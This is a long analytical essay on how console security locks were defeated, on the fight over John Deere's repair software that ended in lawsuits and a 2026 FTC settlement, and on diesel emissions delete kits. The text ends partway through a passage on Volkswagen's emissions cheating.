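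The next table uses these times for the first Xbox, the Wii and homebrew on the Xbox 360. Homebrew is software that hobbyists write for a console without the maker's permission.

| Console | Launch | First public defeat | Type of flaw | Did later hardware close it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlayStation | December 1994 | Modchips, by the late 1990s | The disc check accepted an imitated signal | No |
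| Xbox | November 2001 | About 4 months | Secret start-up code crossed an exposed connection | Microsoft changed the code, and hackers defeated the new version |
| Xbox 360 | November 2005 | 2006 for copied discs, about 12 months for homebrew | Modifiable disc drive, then a software error | An update closed the software error, but the drives were still open in 2010 |
| PlayStation 3 | November 2006 | August 2010 | Software error, then a leaked signing key | Partly, in the last models |
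| Wii | November 2006 | About 1 month | Modifiable disc drive, then a faulty signature check | Yes for the signature check, after about 30 million consoles |
| Xbox One | November 2013 | March 2026 | Fault injection against the boot ROM | The attack works only on the original model |
| Nintendo Switch | March 2017 | April 2018 | Error in the boot ROM | Yes, from mid-2018 |

Microsoft hid the first Xbox's initial startup code in a support chip, so the main processor had to fetch it over a connection on the circuit board. Intercepting data on such a fast connection would once have required expensive laboratory equipment, but by 2002 cheap programmable chips could keep up. Huang, then a doctoral student, exposed the weakness by recording the code as it passed. A commenter calling himself Felix, writing under Steil's later essay on the subject, put the cost of the equipment at less than $200.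 Huang ruined one console, and only because he was curious about the inside of a chip. Later consoles kept their initial startup code inside the processor.

Before Microsoft's next console, the Xbox 360, went on sale, bit-tech quoted the company's Chris Satchell as predicting that "sooner or later someone will work out how to circumvent security". Hackers first modified the disc drive's firmware so that it reported copied discs as genuine. Running homebrew required exploiting an error in the hypervisor, the program that supervises all other software on the console. Microsoft fixed the error with an update that also blew tiny fuses inside the processor, so that the console would no longer run the older, vulnerable version.

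The Wii shows how far the share of vulnerable machines can differ from the share that owners modify. A transcript of *Console Hacking 2010* (2010), fail0verflow's talk at the Chaos Communication Congress, gives sales of 73 million, of which about 30 million, or 41 per cent, were built with the faulty signature check. About a million people, just over 1 per cent of owners, used the group's Homebrew Channel. The share of Wiis that were modified must have been higher, because many owners fitted drive chips to play copied games and had no interest in homebrew.

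In *The Power of Physical Access*, Trent (2019) took the Nintendo Switch as proof that console locks always fail against an attacker with physical access. Hackers had defeated the Switch's lock 13 months after launch through a flaw in the boot ROM of its Nvidia processor. Nintendo could not repair the consoles it had already sold, but it fixed the flaw in new ones within a few months. After that, a single method no longer worked on every console, and owners of the newer ones had to install a modchip in each.

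### How the PlayStation 3 fell

The first product to defeat the PlayStation 3 was PSJailbreak, a USB device that an Australian company announced in August 2010. It exploited an error in how the console handled USB accessories to gain control of the system that runs games. It worked without compromising the console's hypervisor or its isolated security processor, because the hypervisor never checked whether the code it allowed to run carried Sony's signature. In the words of the Chaos Communication Congress transcript, "you can break 20% of the security and copy games". Within weeks, other hackers had reproduced the method on ordinary programmable devices.

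fail0verflow then found a much worse error. Sony signed its firmware with an algorithm called ECDSA, which combines the private key k with a random number m that the signer must keep secret and never use twice:

s = (h + k × r) ÷ m

The division is a special kind used in cryptography. Anyone with the signed file can read or compute s, h and r, so one signature gives one equation with two unknowns, k and m. A second signature normally adds another equation but also another unknown, so nobody can solve for k however many signatures they collect. Sony used the same m every time, so two signatures gave two equations with only two unknowns. Schneier (2011), in *Sony PS3 Security Broken*, blamed a lack of attention to the random number generator.

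With the private key, the group could produce signatures that the console accepted as Sony's. Sony could not replace the earliest start-up code in consoles it had sold, so much of the damage was permanent. The group did not yet have the key for signing games, and its members claimed not to want it. The conference programme's entry for the talk, by bushing and colleagues, puts PlayStation 3 sales at more than 35 million.

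### Did Linux protect the PlayStation 3?

The PlayStation 3's lock held almost four times as long as the Xbox 360's, although Sony's security turned out to be worse. Steil (2010), in *Playstation 3 Hacking*, argued that hobbyists had little reason to attack the lock because they could already run their own programs through OtherOS, an option that let owners install the free operating system Linux. In September 2009 Sony launched a slimmer model without OtherOS, and in April 2010 it removed the option from older consoles through an update. Steil claimed that the PlayStation 3 might never have been hacked if Sony had kept OtherOS.

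The timing fits his account. PSJailbreak appeared 45 months after launch but only 11 months after the slim model, close to the 12 months the Xbox 360 had lasted. GamesIndustry.biz's *Hackers destroy PS3 security in response to OtherOS removal* reports that fail0verflow named the removal of OtherOS as its motivation, and the group first used the PSJailbreak method to get Linux running again, including on the slim model.

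But Steil chose his starting point after he knew the result. Counting from April 2010, when most existing owners lost OtherOS, gives only four months. PSJailbreak also fits his argument poorly, because a company developed it to sell and its customers mainly wanted to copy games. Several readers doubted that anyone could have found the flaw, built a product and organised its manufacture in four months. If they are right, the work started before April 2010, though it could still have started after the slim model launched.

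OtherOS may have helped attackers as well. In January 2010 the hacker George Hotz gained control of the hypervisor on an older console from within Linux. Steil told a reader that Hotz had started because the slim model lacked the option. The option may therefore have reduced the number of people who wanted to defeat the lock while giving those who remained a better place to start.

Readers also disputed the motives in Steil's table. The table lists Linux and homebrew as the reasons for attacking the Xbox 360, but leaves out the modified disc drives of 2006, which were made to play copied games. One reader, who claimed to have written a console hack himself, admitted that he had added anti-piracy measures only to protect himself from blame.

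These objections don't rule out a narrower version of the argument. People who wanted free games had a motive from the start, but for almost four years nobody sold them a way to copy PlayStation 3 games. Steil notes that hobbyists usually find the flaw and companies then turn it into a modchip. OtherOS probably kept many hobbyists away, so the modchip companies had to do the research themselves. Similarly, the GameCube's security was weak, but Steil believed it lasted a year because hackers were busy with the more powerful Xbox. Nobody can say how long a lack of interest would have protected the PlayStation 3.

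### The design of the Xbox One

Microsoft launched the Xbox One in November 2013. Tony Chen, its security architect, observed in *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* (2019) that owners had modified every earlier console to play copied games. He claimed that the Xbox One and Sony's PlayStation 4 had gone almost six years without this happening. He was wrong about the PlayStation 4, because fail0verflow had demonstrated Linux on it at the end of 2015, and by early 2018 owners who had not updated their consoles could play copied games.

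3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), written by someone who attended Chen's talk, sets out his reasoning. The designers of an ordinary computer protect its owner from outsiders, but Chen's team had to treat the owner as the attacker. The team trusted only the main chip, whose details, 28 nanometres wide, were too small for an owner to alter at a reasonable price. An owner could replace the disc drive, the hard disk or the memory with a device that imitated it.

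Chen's team also wanted defeating the lock to cost an attacker more than the price of ten games, or about $600. The team accepted that an attacker with a semiconductor laboratory could still succeed. In effect, Microsoft tried to raise the cost per machine. A $50 modchip pays for itself after one copied game, but a $600 one would take ten. Huang assumed in his slides that an owner of the first Xbox would spend about $1,000 on games, so someone who planned to copy all of them would still have saved $400.

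A separate security processor inside the main chip controlled the start-up. It checked each stage of the software before running it, and released each key only at the stage that needed it. The console re-encrypted games before placing them in memory, so that an owner who tapped the memory would learn nothing useful. Fuses prevented a return to older software. Microsoft could also replace every layer except the security processor's boot ROM. RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), the summary of a conference talk, explains that the keys changed from version to version, so an attacker who defeated one version could not decrypt the next.

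Microsoft also gave owners an official way to run their own software. From 2016 they could pay a small fee to switch an ordinary Xbox One into a developer mode. In this mode the console ran programs they had written or downloaded, including emulators of older consoles, but not the games they had bought. The mode resembled OtherOS, but Microsoft did not remove it.

### The attack of 2026

In March 2026 the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented Bliss, a successful attack on the Xbox One's boot ROM, at the reverse-engineering conference RE//verse. Pure Xbox's *The Day Has Finally Arrived, Xbox One Receives Its First Major Hack* (2026) dates the attack to more than 12 years after the console's launch. TechSpot described it as the first public, reproducible breach of the console's hardware defences. In July 2024 a hacker had published a way through the software defences, but it gave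 control only of the part of the system that runs ordinary apps, not the part that runs games.

Gaasedelen used fault injection, briefly disturbing the chip's supply voltage twice during a single start-up. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* puts the chance of success at about 1 per cent for each disturbance, and so about 1 in 10,000 for both. Finding the right settings took millions of trial runs. Microsoft had disabled the usual connections for observing the chip and added random delays to disrupt an attacker's timing. Schneier's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (2026) describes the new tools Gaasedelen had to develop because he could not see inside the console.

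Gaasedelen took control of the console's start-up by disturbing its power, although the boot ROM contained only about 19 kilobytes of code and Microsoft had reviewed it heavily. Microsoft had assumed that code so small and well checked would withstand such an attack. The console's cryptography was sound, but Gaasedelen gained control before the console checked any signatures, so he could run his own code at every later stage and decrypt all of the firmware.

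According to TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked*, the Bliss attack works only on the original console and is impractical for widespread use. In *Hardening With Hardware*, Microsoft's Weston (2018) mentioned that a later model, the Xbox One X, had protection against such disturbances, but nobody has shown publicly that this protection is what stops Bliss. The attack also leaves the boot ROM unchanged, so an owner would presumably have to repeat it every time the console starts. If each attempt took one second, 10,000 attempts would take almost three hours.

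For now, Bliss therefore defeats the lock only one console at a time, and ordinary owners still could not buy or download it when Gaasedelen spoke. But other researchers can now search the decrypted firmware for software errors, and one might be exploitable on every console that runs the same version. Microsoft could fix such an error with an update, as it did on the Xbox 360.

### Better engineering or less motive

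The lock may have held for so long because it was better than its predecessors. Gaasedelen's work supports this, because even a skilled researcher had to build his own instruments and run the console millions of times. TweakTown mentions numerous failed attempts by others, and 3mdeb's account of Chen's talk describes a group that bought several consoles and scraped a chip away layer by layer to find where to drill. The account does not make clear which model they attacked or how much they gained.

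Alternatively, the lock may have held because few people cared to break it. Most Xbox One games were also available for ordinary computers, where copying and cheating were easier. Hobbyists could run their own software in the console's developer mode. OpenCritic's *The Xbox One, Once Dubbed Microsoft’s “Most Secure Product Ever”* adds that the console sold poorly, which made the market for modchips smaller.

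The PlayStation 4 is an imperfect comparison for the Xbox One. Both consoles went on sale in the same month with AMD processors, and the PlayStation 4 was hacked much earlier. But besides a weaker lock, it had more owners, more exclusive games and no official route to homebrew. In fail0verflow's *Console Hacking 2015*, a member recalls dismissing it as "a glorified PC" two years earlier, before deciding that it was "hard enough to be interesting, and easy enough to be practical".

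The two explanations probably worked together. The engineering made an attack so laborious that only a very determined person would finish it, and the console gave few people a reason to be that determined. A lack of motive doesn't explain the difficulty that Gaasedelen met. For an AI chip, the harder question is how long the lock would have held against a well-paid team that began in 2013. We can't answer that from the engineering alone. The twelve years don't settle it either, because nobody has published an estimate of how many hours skilled people spent attacking the Xbox One.

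The economic target also did not account for attackers who don't weigh the cost of breaking the lock against the price of games, and Gaasedelen seems to have been one. OpenCritic reports that he called hacking a console a "rite of passage". It also suggests that Microsoft provoked hackers when its director of operating system security, Dave Weston, called the Xbox One the company's most secure product ever. The console's reputation for being unbreakable gave people a reason to attack it even after it had lost most of its commercial value.

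### Bans from online services

Besides locking the hardware, console makers can shut modified consoles out of the online services they have run since the mid-2000s, which owners use to play against each other and download games. According to bushing and colleagues, the Wii, the Xbox 360 and the PlayStation 3 all had keys unique to each machine. A maker can use such a key to identify a particular console and refuse it permanently, even if the owner opens a new account.

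Microsoft used this power on a large scale in November 2009, when it banned modified Xbox 360s from its Xbox Live service. The company said only that the bans affected a small percentage of its 20 million members, while press estimates went as high as a million consoles. In 2010, Sony released an update that removed OtherOS, the feature that let PlayStation 3 owners run Linux. The update was voluntary, but Steil notes that owners who declined it lost all online features.

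A ban adds a penalty for each machine, which an owner can roughly price. Suppose a replacement console costs $300 and the maker detects one modified console in three. The expected penalty is $100, or about the price of two games. This will deter someone who plays mostly online and copies little, but not someone who copies dozens of games and plays alone. The maker also has to keep up with attempts to evade detection. One of Steil's readers pointed out that the developers of modified Xbox 360 drives kept releasing new firmware to hide from Microsoft. Still, a ban does not depend on the lock in the owner's console. The maker can impose it years after the lock is defeated, and the owner cannot reverse it by modifying the console because the decision is made on the maker's servers.

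### Prosecutions and Team Xecuter

Governments can also take legal action against people who make and fit modchips. The blog post *Aussie High Court rule in Playstation2 mod chip case* (b2fxxx, 2005) reports that American courts had by then jailed at least two men for fitting them. The law was less clear elsewhere. In Australia, Sony sued Stevens under a statute against devices that get around a "technological protection measure". The High Court ruled for Stevens in October 2005 because the statute covered measures that prevent or inhibit copyright infringement, and Sony's disc check only stopped people from playing copies they had already made. Parliament broadened the law the following year.

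The most serious known case involved Team Xecuter, a group that sold modchips and software for the Switch and other Nintendo consoles. In October 2020 American prosecutors announced charges against three men, Max Louarn, Yuanning Chen and Gary Bowser. Bowser, a Canadian who had promoted the products, pleaded guilty, and in February 2022 a federal court in Seattle sentenced him to 40 months in prison. He agreed to pay Nintendo $4.5 million in restitution and another $10 million to settle a civil suit.

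These penalties were far greater than anything an individual owner risked, and they fell on the business that supplied the means of defeating the lock. Such a prosecution can work well when every console needs its own chip, because owners then depend on a steady supply. It is less effective once the design is public. Other manufacturers copied Team Xecuter's chip for the newer Switch models, and free software did most of what the group had charged for.

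### The newest consoles

The locks on the current generation of consoles have had mixed results. Sony's PlayStation 5 went on sale in November 2020, and in October 2022 hackers published a way to run their own code on consoles whose firmware was about a year old. The method did not work on consoles with the latest updates, and owners could not return those consoles to the older firmware. The main obstacle for most owners was therefore finding a console that had stayed offline. Bliss does not work on Microsoft's Xbox Series X and S, which also went on sale in November 2020.

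Nintendo launched the Switch 2 in June 2025. On the first day, a researcher showed his own code running inside one of the console's programs, but he did not gain control of the system. By the end of that year, nobody had publicly defeated the lock in full. Nintendo can also ban consoles from its online services, and within weeks of the launch, owners who had used a cartridge that can hold copied games reported that it had banned their new consoles.

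## Software locks on tractors and the fight over repair tools

Tractor makers constantly have to open their locks for people outside the company, because independent dealers repair their machines, while console makers have little reason to do so. Deere & Company, which makes John Deere machines, gave its dealers a program that opens the lock but withheld the full version from its customers. Some owners bought copies of the program, and a researcher broke into the hardware. Legal action eventually did more for owners than either of these, but it took more than ten years.

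### How a tractor ties repairs to software

A modern tractor or combine harvester contains many small computers, called electronic control units, or controllers. One controls the engine, another the transmission, and others the hydraulics and the screen in the cab. When a sensor reading falls outside the expected range, a controller stores a fault code. For some codes it only switches on a warning light, while for others it reduces the engine's power (a derate) or stops the machine.

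After replacing a broken part, a mechanic may also have to clear the fault code to get the machine working, and a new controller needs Deere's software for that particular machine, a step known as pairing. This takes a laptop with the right repair program and an adapter that connects it to the tractor. *Right to repair and subsidiarity* (Russo, 2026) quotes Aaron Lehman, a farmer and the president of the Iowa Farmers Union, who says the machine shuts down or shows error codes until the dealer sends a technician with "proprietary pairing software".

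Deere made two versions of the program. According to a statement by John Deere (2025), the owners' version, Customer Service ADVISOR, provided manuals, cleared codes, took readings and performed "limited calibrations". Only the dealers' version could perform every electronic repair. It also gave access to DTAC, Deere's technical assistance centre for dealers. The National Agricultural Law Center's *Deere Agrees to Settle FTC Lawsuit* describes DTAC as a collection of known solutions with a helpdesk run by Deere's engineers.

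Deere's lock checks whether a controller has the right software. The machine would not work properly until someone installed that software, and owners could not do so without the dealers' program. The lock could therefore stop a farmer who had only fitted a genuine spare part, whereas a console's lock mostly stops people from doing things the maker never wanted, such as playing copied games.

### What a breakdown costs

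Kevin Kenney, a repair campaigner in Nebraska, told the technology site Motherboard in 2017 that Deere charged $230, plus $130 an hour, for a technician to drive out and authorise a part. Waiting for the technician could cost far more during harvest, though in February it might cost nothing. A farmer with 1,000 acres of maize still to harvest, worth $800 an acre, would lose $8,000 of crop in a two-day wait if wind, pests and rot destroyed half a per cent of it each day. A three-hour visit at the rates Kenney quoted would cost $620.

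The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group that campaigns for repair rights, estimated in *Out to Pasture* (2023) that downtime from repair restrictions costs US farmers an average of $3,348 each per year, or about $3 billion in total. The estimate comes from a survey of 53 farmers, and those with bad experiences were probably more likely to answer. An annual average is also a poor measure of the motive to defeat the lock, which is strongest in the few weeks when a crop is ready and the dealer's technicians are busiest.

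### Copied dealer software

In March 2017 Motherboard reported that American farmers were buying copied Deere software on invitation-only forums, much of it from Ukraine and Poland. The sellers offered the dealers' diagnostic program, the files that program each controller, drivers for the adapter, licence-key generators, and software that changed a machine's speed limit.

A farmer could use a copied diagnostic program for an ordinary repair without breaking the tractor's locks. The controllers accepted the program's commands because they were the same ones a dealer would send. This was closer to evasion than to a bypass, and it resembled the PlayStation modchip that imitated a genuine disc. Modified firmware, by contrast, changed what the machine would allow.

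Nobody knows how many farmers used the copies, or how long the trade had existed before Motherboard reported it. Buyers took some risk by connecting software from anonymous sellers to a machine that can cost several hundred thousand dollars.

### Leakage through authorised dealers

The program that unlocks Deere's tractors could be copied because technicians had to use it in workshops that Deere did not run. Deere sells farm equipment through well over a thousand dealer locations in the United States alone, and each has technicians who carry the program on a laptop. A technician can lend the laptop to a friend, keep a copy of the program after changing jobs, or have the laptop stolen.

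Even if every dealer is careful, the risk of a leak accumulates across dealers and over time. Suppose there are 1,000 locations and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of leaking a usable copy. If the leaks are independent, the chance that none of them leaks in a year is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or 37 per cent. The chance of at least one leak is therefore 63 per cent within one year and 95 per cent within three. Making every dealer ten times as careful would reduce the three-year figure to 26 per cent, but the chance would still reach 63 per cent after ten years. These rates are invented, but the risk accumulates in the same way for any controller with thousands of authorised users. A single leak is enough to spread the program, because buyers can copy software at almost no cost.

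No public evidence traces the 2017 copies to particular dealers, and someone could have taken them from Deere. But dealers are the more likely source because they had the program in far more places than Deere did.

A manufacturer can limit the damage from a leak by tying the program to personal accounts and having its own servers approve each session. A leaked copy then stops working once the manufacturer closes the account, much as Microsoft could shut a modified Xbox out of its online service. This is difficult on farms, because many fields have poor mobile coverage and a tractor may need repair where there is no signal. If the program works offline, the manufacturer cannot revoke access until the laptop next connects.

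### The display jailbreak of 2022

In August 2022 a security researcher known as Sick Codes showed at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas, that he had taken full control of two Deere touchscreen displays used in tractor cabs, the 2630 and the 4240. He spent months on trial and error and had to alter the displays' circuit boards, according to a WIRED report summarised by the trade publication Precision Farming Dealer. Deere's software was supposed to give deep access only to dealers, but he made a display treat him as a dealer without using a leaked program. This gave him access to more than 1.5 gigabytes of logs meant for authorised technicians, which led him to another weakness.

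Deere replied that he had needed "invasive/persistent physical access", had taken the hardware apart and had reverse-engineered the software. It added that no customer's or dealer's equipment, networks or data had been at risk. This is a reasonable answer to the worry that strangers could take over tractors through the internet, but a weak defence of a lock meant to keep owners out, because owners have all the physical access they want.

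Still, the demonstration gave farmers little they could use. The method required delicate soldering on every display, and few farmers would risk ruining an expensive screen during harvest. Sick Codes ran the 1990s video game *Doom* on his display, which proved that he controlled it but did not pair a controller or restart an engine. He suggested that someone could use the vulnerabilities to build a tool that made the process easier, but no such tool seems to have reached ordinary owners.

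Deere could also repair some of the flaws he found. He had presented software flaws in its equipment at the same conference a year earlier, and manufacturers including Deere began fixing some of them after he went public. In July 2022, a month before the second talk, Deere invited 20 college students to hack one of its tractors to find more flaws.

### The copyright exemptions

An American farmer who got past the lock could be breaking copyright law, even on a tractor they owned outright. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbids circumventing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, and the software in a tractor's controllers is such a work. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions. In October 2015 the Librarian granted one for cars, trucks and farm vehicles over Deere's opposition, and it took effect a year later. It let owners circumvent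 the locks to diagnose, repair or lawfully modify their vehicles, but did not protect them if they broke safety or emissions rules in doing so.

The first version of the repair exemption required owners to do the work themselves. The 2018 renewal dropped this condition, which helped farmers who relied on a mechanic. According to Mondaq, a site that publishes commentary by lawyers, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, supported renewing and expanding the repair exemptions in 2024.

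The exemptions let farmers break the locks on their own tractors, but the same statute separately bans making and selling circumvention tools, and the Librarian cannot grant exemptions from that ban. A company that sells farmers a program to break the locks therefore still risks a lawsuit, and very few farmers could write such a program themselves. The exemptions cover only the software inside the vehicle, so they do not legalise pirated copies of the dealers' program, and they never obliged Deere to supply it.

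### The antitrust suits

Farmers took a different approach in 2022, when they sued Deere for monopolising the repair of its machines. The FTC, Illinois and Minnesota sued too on 15 January 2025, and Arizona, Michigan and Wisconsin joined them a month later. The FTC argued that Deere had used its control of the full repair program to keep farmers and independent mechanics out of the repair market, a claim that did not depend on who may break a lock. Deere denied this and, according to CBS News' *John Deere owners will get the right to repair their own*, argued that it could not monopolise repair services because it did not directly provide them.

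In June 2025, the court refused Deere's request to reject the FTC's case before trial. Seven weeks later, Deere launched a program for owners, Operations Center PRO Service. Waldschmidt (2025), in *Deere Launches Operations Center Pro Service for Equipment Self-Repair*, reported that owners could now install software on replacement controllers, which had previously required a dealer. Deere must have started building the program before the ruling, because software of this kind takes longer than seven weeks to build. Andrew Ferguson, an FTC commissioner who voted against filing the suit, objected at the time that it interrupted active settlement talks with Deere, so the company may already have been preparing to make concessions.

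The farmers settled first, in April 2026. Deere agreed to pay $99 million, without admitting wrongdoing, and to give owners and independent mechanics access to its repair tools. The settlement covers well over 200,000 farmers, according to a court filing cited in DTN's *Deere Settles Repair Lawsuit for $99M* (2026), so the average is less than $495 each before legal costs. The farmers' lawyers told the court that settling made sense because the appeals court had not yet decided how to define a market for the repair of a single brand, and losing there could have left farmers with nothing after several more years.

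The access to tools may be worth more than the money. News From The States reports that the settlement's website values the access at between $293.9 million and $648 million. Spread over 200,000 farmers and ten years, that is roughly $150 to $320 per farmer per year, less than a tenth of the loss in the US PIRG survey. The gap is wide enough to suggest that the survey overstated what the average Deere owner would gain from better access, although the two figures probably count different things and both come from people with a stake in the answer.

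Judge Iain Johnston gave the settlement preliminary approval on 18 May 2026, according to DTN's *Deere Planned Settlement Clears Hurdle* (2026). He issued an amended approval in August. Western Ag Network's *John Deere $99 Million Right-to-Repair Settlement Moves Toward Approval* (2026) puts the final approval hearing on 19 January 2027. Jared Wilson, a Missouri farmer and former lead plaintiff, has objected that the compensation is too low.

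### The settlement of 8 July 2026

The agreement with the FTC and the five states contains no compensation for farmers. Deere pays the states $1 million towards their costs, and for ten years it must offer owners and independent mechanics the same repair functions that its dealers have. The terms are in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026), a text that Deere and the plaintiffs submitted for the judge's signature. It sets out when owners receive each function:

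| Available from | Main functions |
|---|---|
| Date of the order | Reading and clearing fault codes, pairing new controllers, resetting electronic locks and immobilisers for a repair, restarting a machine after an emissions-related shutdown |
| 1 August 2026 | Reprogramming the controllers of certain older planters and seeders |
| 31 December 2026 | Reprogramming and diagnosis without an internet connection, the rest of the dealers' database of solutions, automatic alerts about a machine's condition |
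| 90 days after a supplier agrees | Several functions for engines that Deere buys from an unnamed company |

The last row concerns a lock that Deere does not fully control. Some of its machines have another company's engine and controllers, and Deere has promised only to use reasonable best efforts to get that company's approval. The supplier has no deadline to answer.

The order also requires Deere to offer owners any new repair tool that it gives to more than half of its American dealer locations. Without this rule, Deere could have satisfied the order with its current program and then moved its dealers to a better one. Dealers also may not retaliate against customers who do their own repairs, for example by refusing them parts or financing.

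Deere may charge for access, but only on "fair and reasonable" terms. The order lists seven factors for judging them, including what dealers pay, what other manufacturers charge and what owners can afford. It sets no maximum price, so a dispute over subscription prices could return to court.

Paul, Weiss' *FTC Settles Right to Repair Monopolization Case Against Deere*, a law firm's analysis, concludes that the settlement effectively ends the practice of reserving the full repair software for dealers. This is a partial withdrawal, because Deere keeps the lock on the machines but has to let many more people open it. The machines' controllers still need Deere's software, and Deere still runs the accounts through which people get it. The order applies only to farm equipment in the United States, and the National Agricultural Law Center mentions separate litigation over Deere's construction and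 forestry machines.

### Approval and compliance so far

When the FTC announced the settlement, it noted that such an order has the force of law only once the judge signs it. The FTC's case page still listed the matter as pending at the end of July 2026, and no signature has been publicly reported since. The ten years start when the judge enters the order, so the delay does not shorten them. Deere has promised to comply in the meantime.

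Some evidence suggests that it has begun to do so. *New John Deere Tools Give Farmers More Repair Control* (Martin, 2026) reported in early August that Deere had added temporary overrides of emissions systems to PRO Service, so that a farmer can keep a machine running during a repair. This is close to the most contested item on the FTC's list. But the report includes no independent test of whether PRO Service now does everything the dealers' version does.

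More systematic checks will begin only if the judge signs the order. Deere must file its first compliance report 30 days after the order takes effect and another every 60 days until owners have all the functions. The reports must list complaints from owners and explain how Deere set its prices. If Deere breaks the terms, the court can hold it in contempt and extend the order. The plaintiffs can bring a violation to court for up to four years after the ten years end.

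### Safety, emissions and theft

Deere had reasons for the lock besides the repair business. Large farm machines can kill people, and a mechanic who installs the wrong software or calibrates a machine badly may endanger the next driver. Denver Caldwell, Deere's vice president responsible for customer support, mentioned "equipment safety" in his statement on the FTC settlement, reproduced in Power Progress' *Deere, FTC settle farmer’s right to repair dispute* (2026), but gave no figures. To justify excluding owners on these grounds, Deere would need to show that owners' repairs cause more accidents than its dealers' repairs do. The order addresses the risk more narrowly, by requiring access only to calibrations that match the factory's specifications.

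The concern about emissions is better founded. Someone who can reprogram an engine controller to complete a repair may also be able to remove the engine's pollution controls, which federal law forbids. The order therefore allows owners to override an emissions shutdown only in connection with a repair, and the US Environmental Protection Agency has issued guidance on such repairs. A program probably cannot enforce this distinction, because it cannot detect the reason someone is restarting the engine.

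Pairing may also discourage theft. A stolen controller is worth less if nobody can install it without Deere's software, and dealers have locked stolen Deere machines remotely. The order lets owners and independent mechanics reset immobilisers, an ability that would also be useful to thieves. Deere can still require each user to log in, confirm that they may access that particular machine, and require independent mechanics to get the owner's consent.

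These arguments all favour some control over what the program does and who uses it, but they are much weaker as reasons for limiting the full version to dealers. An independent mechanic can have the same training as a dealer's technician, and a dishonest dealer's technician can misuse the program just as easily. Pirated copies had also been on sale for years, so the restriction inconvenienced honest owners, while people willing to buy a copy could get around it.

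### Opposition from owners who wanted to work

Modchip buyers had few political allies, and governments sent some of the sellers to prison. Farmers, who were trying to bring in a harvest with machines they had paid for, had support from politicians of both parties. Colorado passed the first American repair law for farm equipment in 2023. The Iowa House passed a right-to-repair bill with votes from both parties in 2026, but the state Senate had not passed it by autumn. During that year's harvest, Russo defended the right to repair in an Iowa Catholic newspaper, citing the Church's teaching that larger institutions should not take over what smaller groups can do for themselves.

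Ferguson said in January 2025 that the FTC's suit had the "stench of partisan motivation" because the Democratic majority filed it days before Donald Trump's inauguration. Eighteen months later, as the agency's chairman under Trump, he endorsed the settlement, and the commission approved it 2–0. Mondaq's *Right To Repair* describes the case as part of a longer shift that began with a unanimous FTC policy statement in 2021 and continued under both administrations.

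Farmers are an unusually sympathetic group with influence in many states, so owners of other locked machines may not get the same support. Farmers also succeeded slowly. Almost eleven years passed between the first copyright exemption and the July settlement, long enough for many owners to have replaced their tractors.

The settlement may also change who wants to defeat the lock. If Steil was right that Linux kept hobbyists from attacking the PlayStation 3, farmers who only want to repair their machines may likewise have less reason to buy copied software. The remaining customers would mostly want something the official program does not offer, such as more engine power or the permanent removal of emissions controls. That would make the lock easier to defend politically, but those customers have a strong financial motive to defeat it.

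In October 2026 the FTC and the Department of Agriculture opened an industry-wide inquiry into barriers to buying and repairing farm equipment, and invited public comments until 7 December. Asianet Newsable's *DE, CNH, CAT, AGCO Stocks Slump* reported that Deere's shares fell by 3 per cent the day the inquiry opened. Shares in its competitors AGCO and CNH, which had not signed a comparable settlement with the FTC, fell by more than 5 per cent.

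## Diesel delete kits and the retreat from enforcement

The emissions controls on a diesel truck mainly benefit the people who would otherwise breathe its exhaust, while the owner pays to maintain them and gets little in return. In the United States, a regulator controls this lock. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets the pollution limits and requires engines to lose power when certain controls stop working. Owners have defeated the lock on hundreds of thousands of pickups with delete kits, which include both parts that take the place of the controls and software that stops the engine from reacting to their removal. Since August 2025, the EPA has also been dismantling the lock.

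### How the engine enforces its emissions controls

Diesel engines produce soot and nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that irritate the lungs and help form smog. A particulate filter traps the soot, and the engine burns it off from time to time by heating the exhaust, which takes extra fuel. Exhaust gas recirculation sends part of the exhaust back into the cylinders, where it lowers the combustion temperature so less NOx forms. Most newer trucks also spray diesel exhaust fluid, a mixture of urea and water, into the hot exhaust. The urea turns into ammonia, which reacts with the remaining NOx on a catalyst to form nitrogen and water.

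These systems work well when owners maintain them. EPA's enforcement engineers reported in *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020) that a modern diesel pickup emits 0.2 grams of NOx per mile, about a fiftieth of what was standard in the 1980s.

A truck pulls just as strongly when its fluid tank is empty, so a driver would have little reason to refill the tank. Regulators therefore require a derate. The engine computer monitors the fluid and the exhaust through sensors. When it detects a fault, it first shows a warning, then reduces the engine's power, and may finally limit the truck to a very low speed. On many trucks the final limit was 5 miles per hour (mph).

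### What a delete kit changes

Removing the filter or the catalyst alone will usually trigger fault codes and cause the engine computer to limit power. The essential part of a delete kit is therefore the tune, modified engine software that lets the engine run at full power without the controls and suppresses the fault codes and the warning light. The rest of the kit is mostly pipe and plates that replace the missing hardware. The kit is a bypass, because the engine computer no longer acts on the missing controls. The Drive's *EPA Finds Rolling Coal Is Making Pollution Worse in America* reports that many of these products can fool emissions systems well enough to pass a state or local inspection.

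A tune works on every truck with the same engine, so its developer has to solve the problem only once. But sellers lock their tunes too. A buyer typically must supply the truck's identification number, and the software then works on one vehicle at a time, which keeps the cost per truck well above zero. *Enforcement rollback, Trump pardons for diesel ‘defeat devices’ raise pollution concern* (Reichley, 2026) describes a business that charged up to $4,500 a truck to disable the monitoring software remotely.

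EPA's engineers tested trucks with all the emissions controls removed and measured 30 to 300 times the normal NOx, depending on how they drove the truck, and 15 to 40 times the soot. Even with the hardware left in place, a software tune that only recalibrated the engine could triple its NOx emissions in the agency's tests.

### Cheating by manufacturers

Before selling its cars, Volkswagen installed software that reduced the effect of their emissions controls except when it detected an official test. About half a million of these cars were in the United States, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Illegal Tampering by Diesel Pickup Owners Is Worsening Pollution*. The company pleaded guilty in 2017, paid a $2.8 billion criminal fine and agreed to pay $1.5 billion in separate civil settlements, according to CBS News' *Justice Dept. kills cases cracking down on auto emissions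 cheating*. The total comes to about $8,600 per U.S. car.

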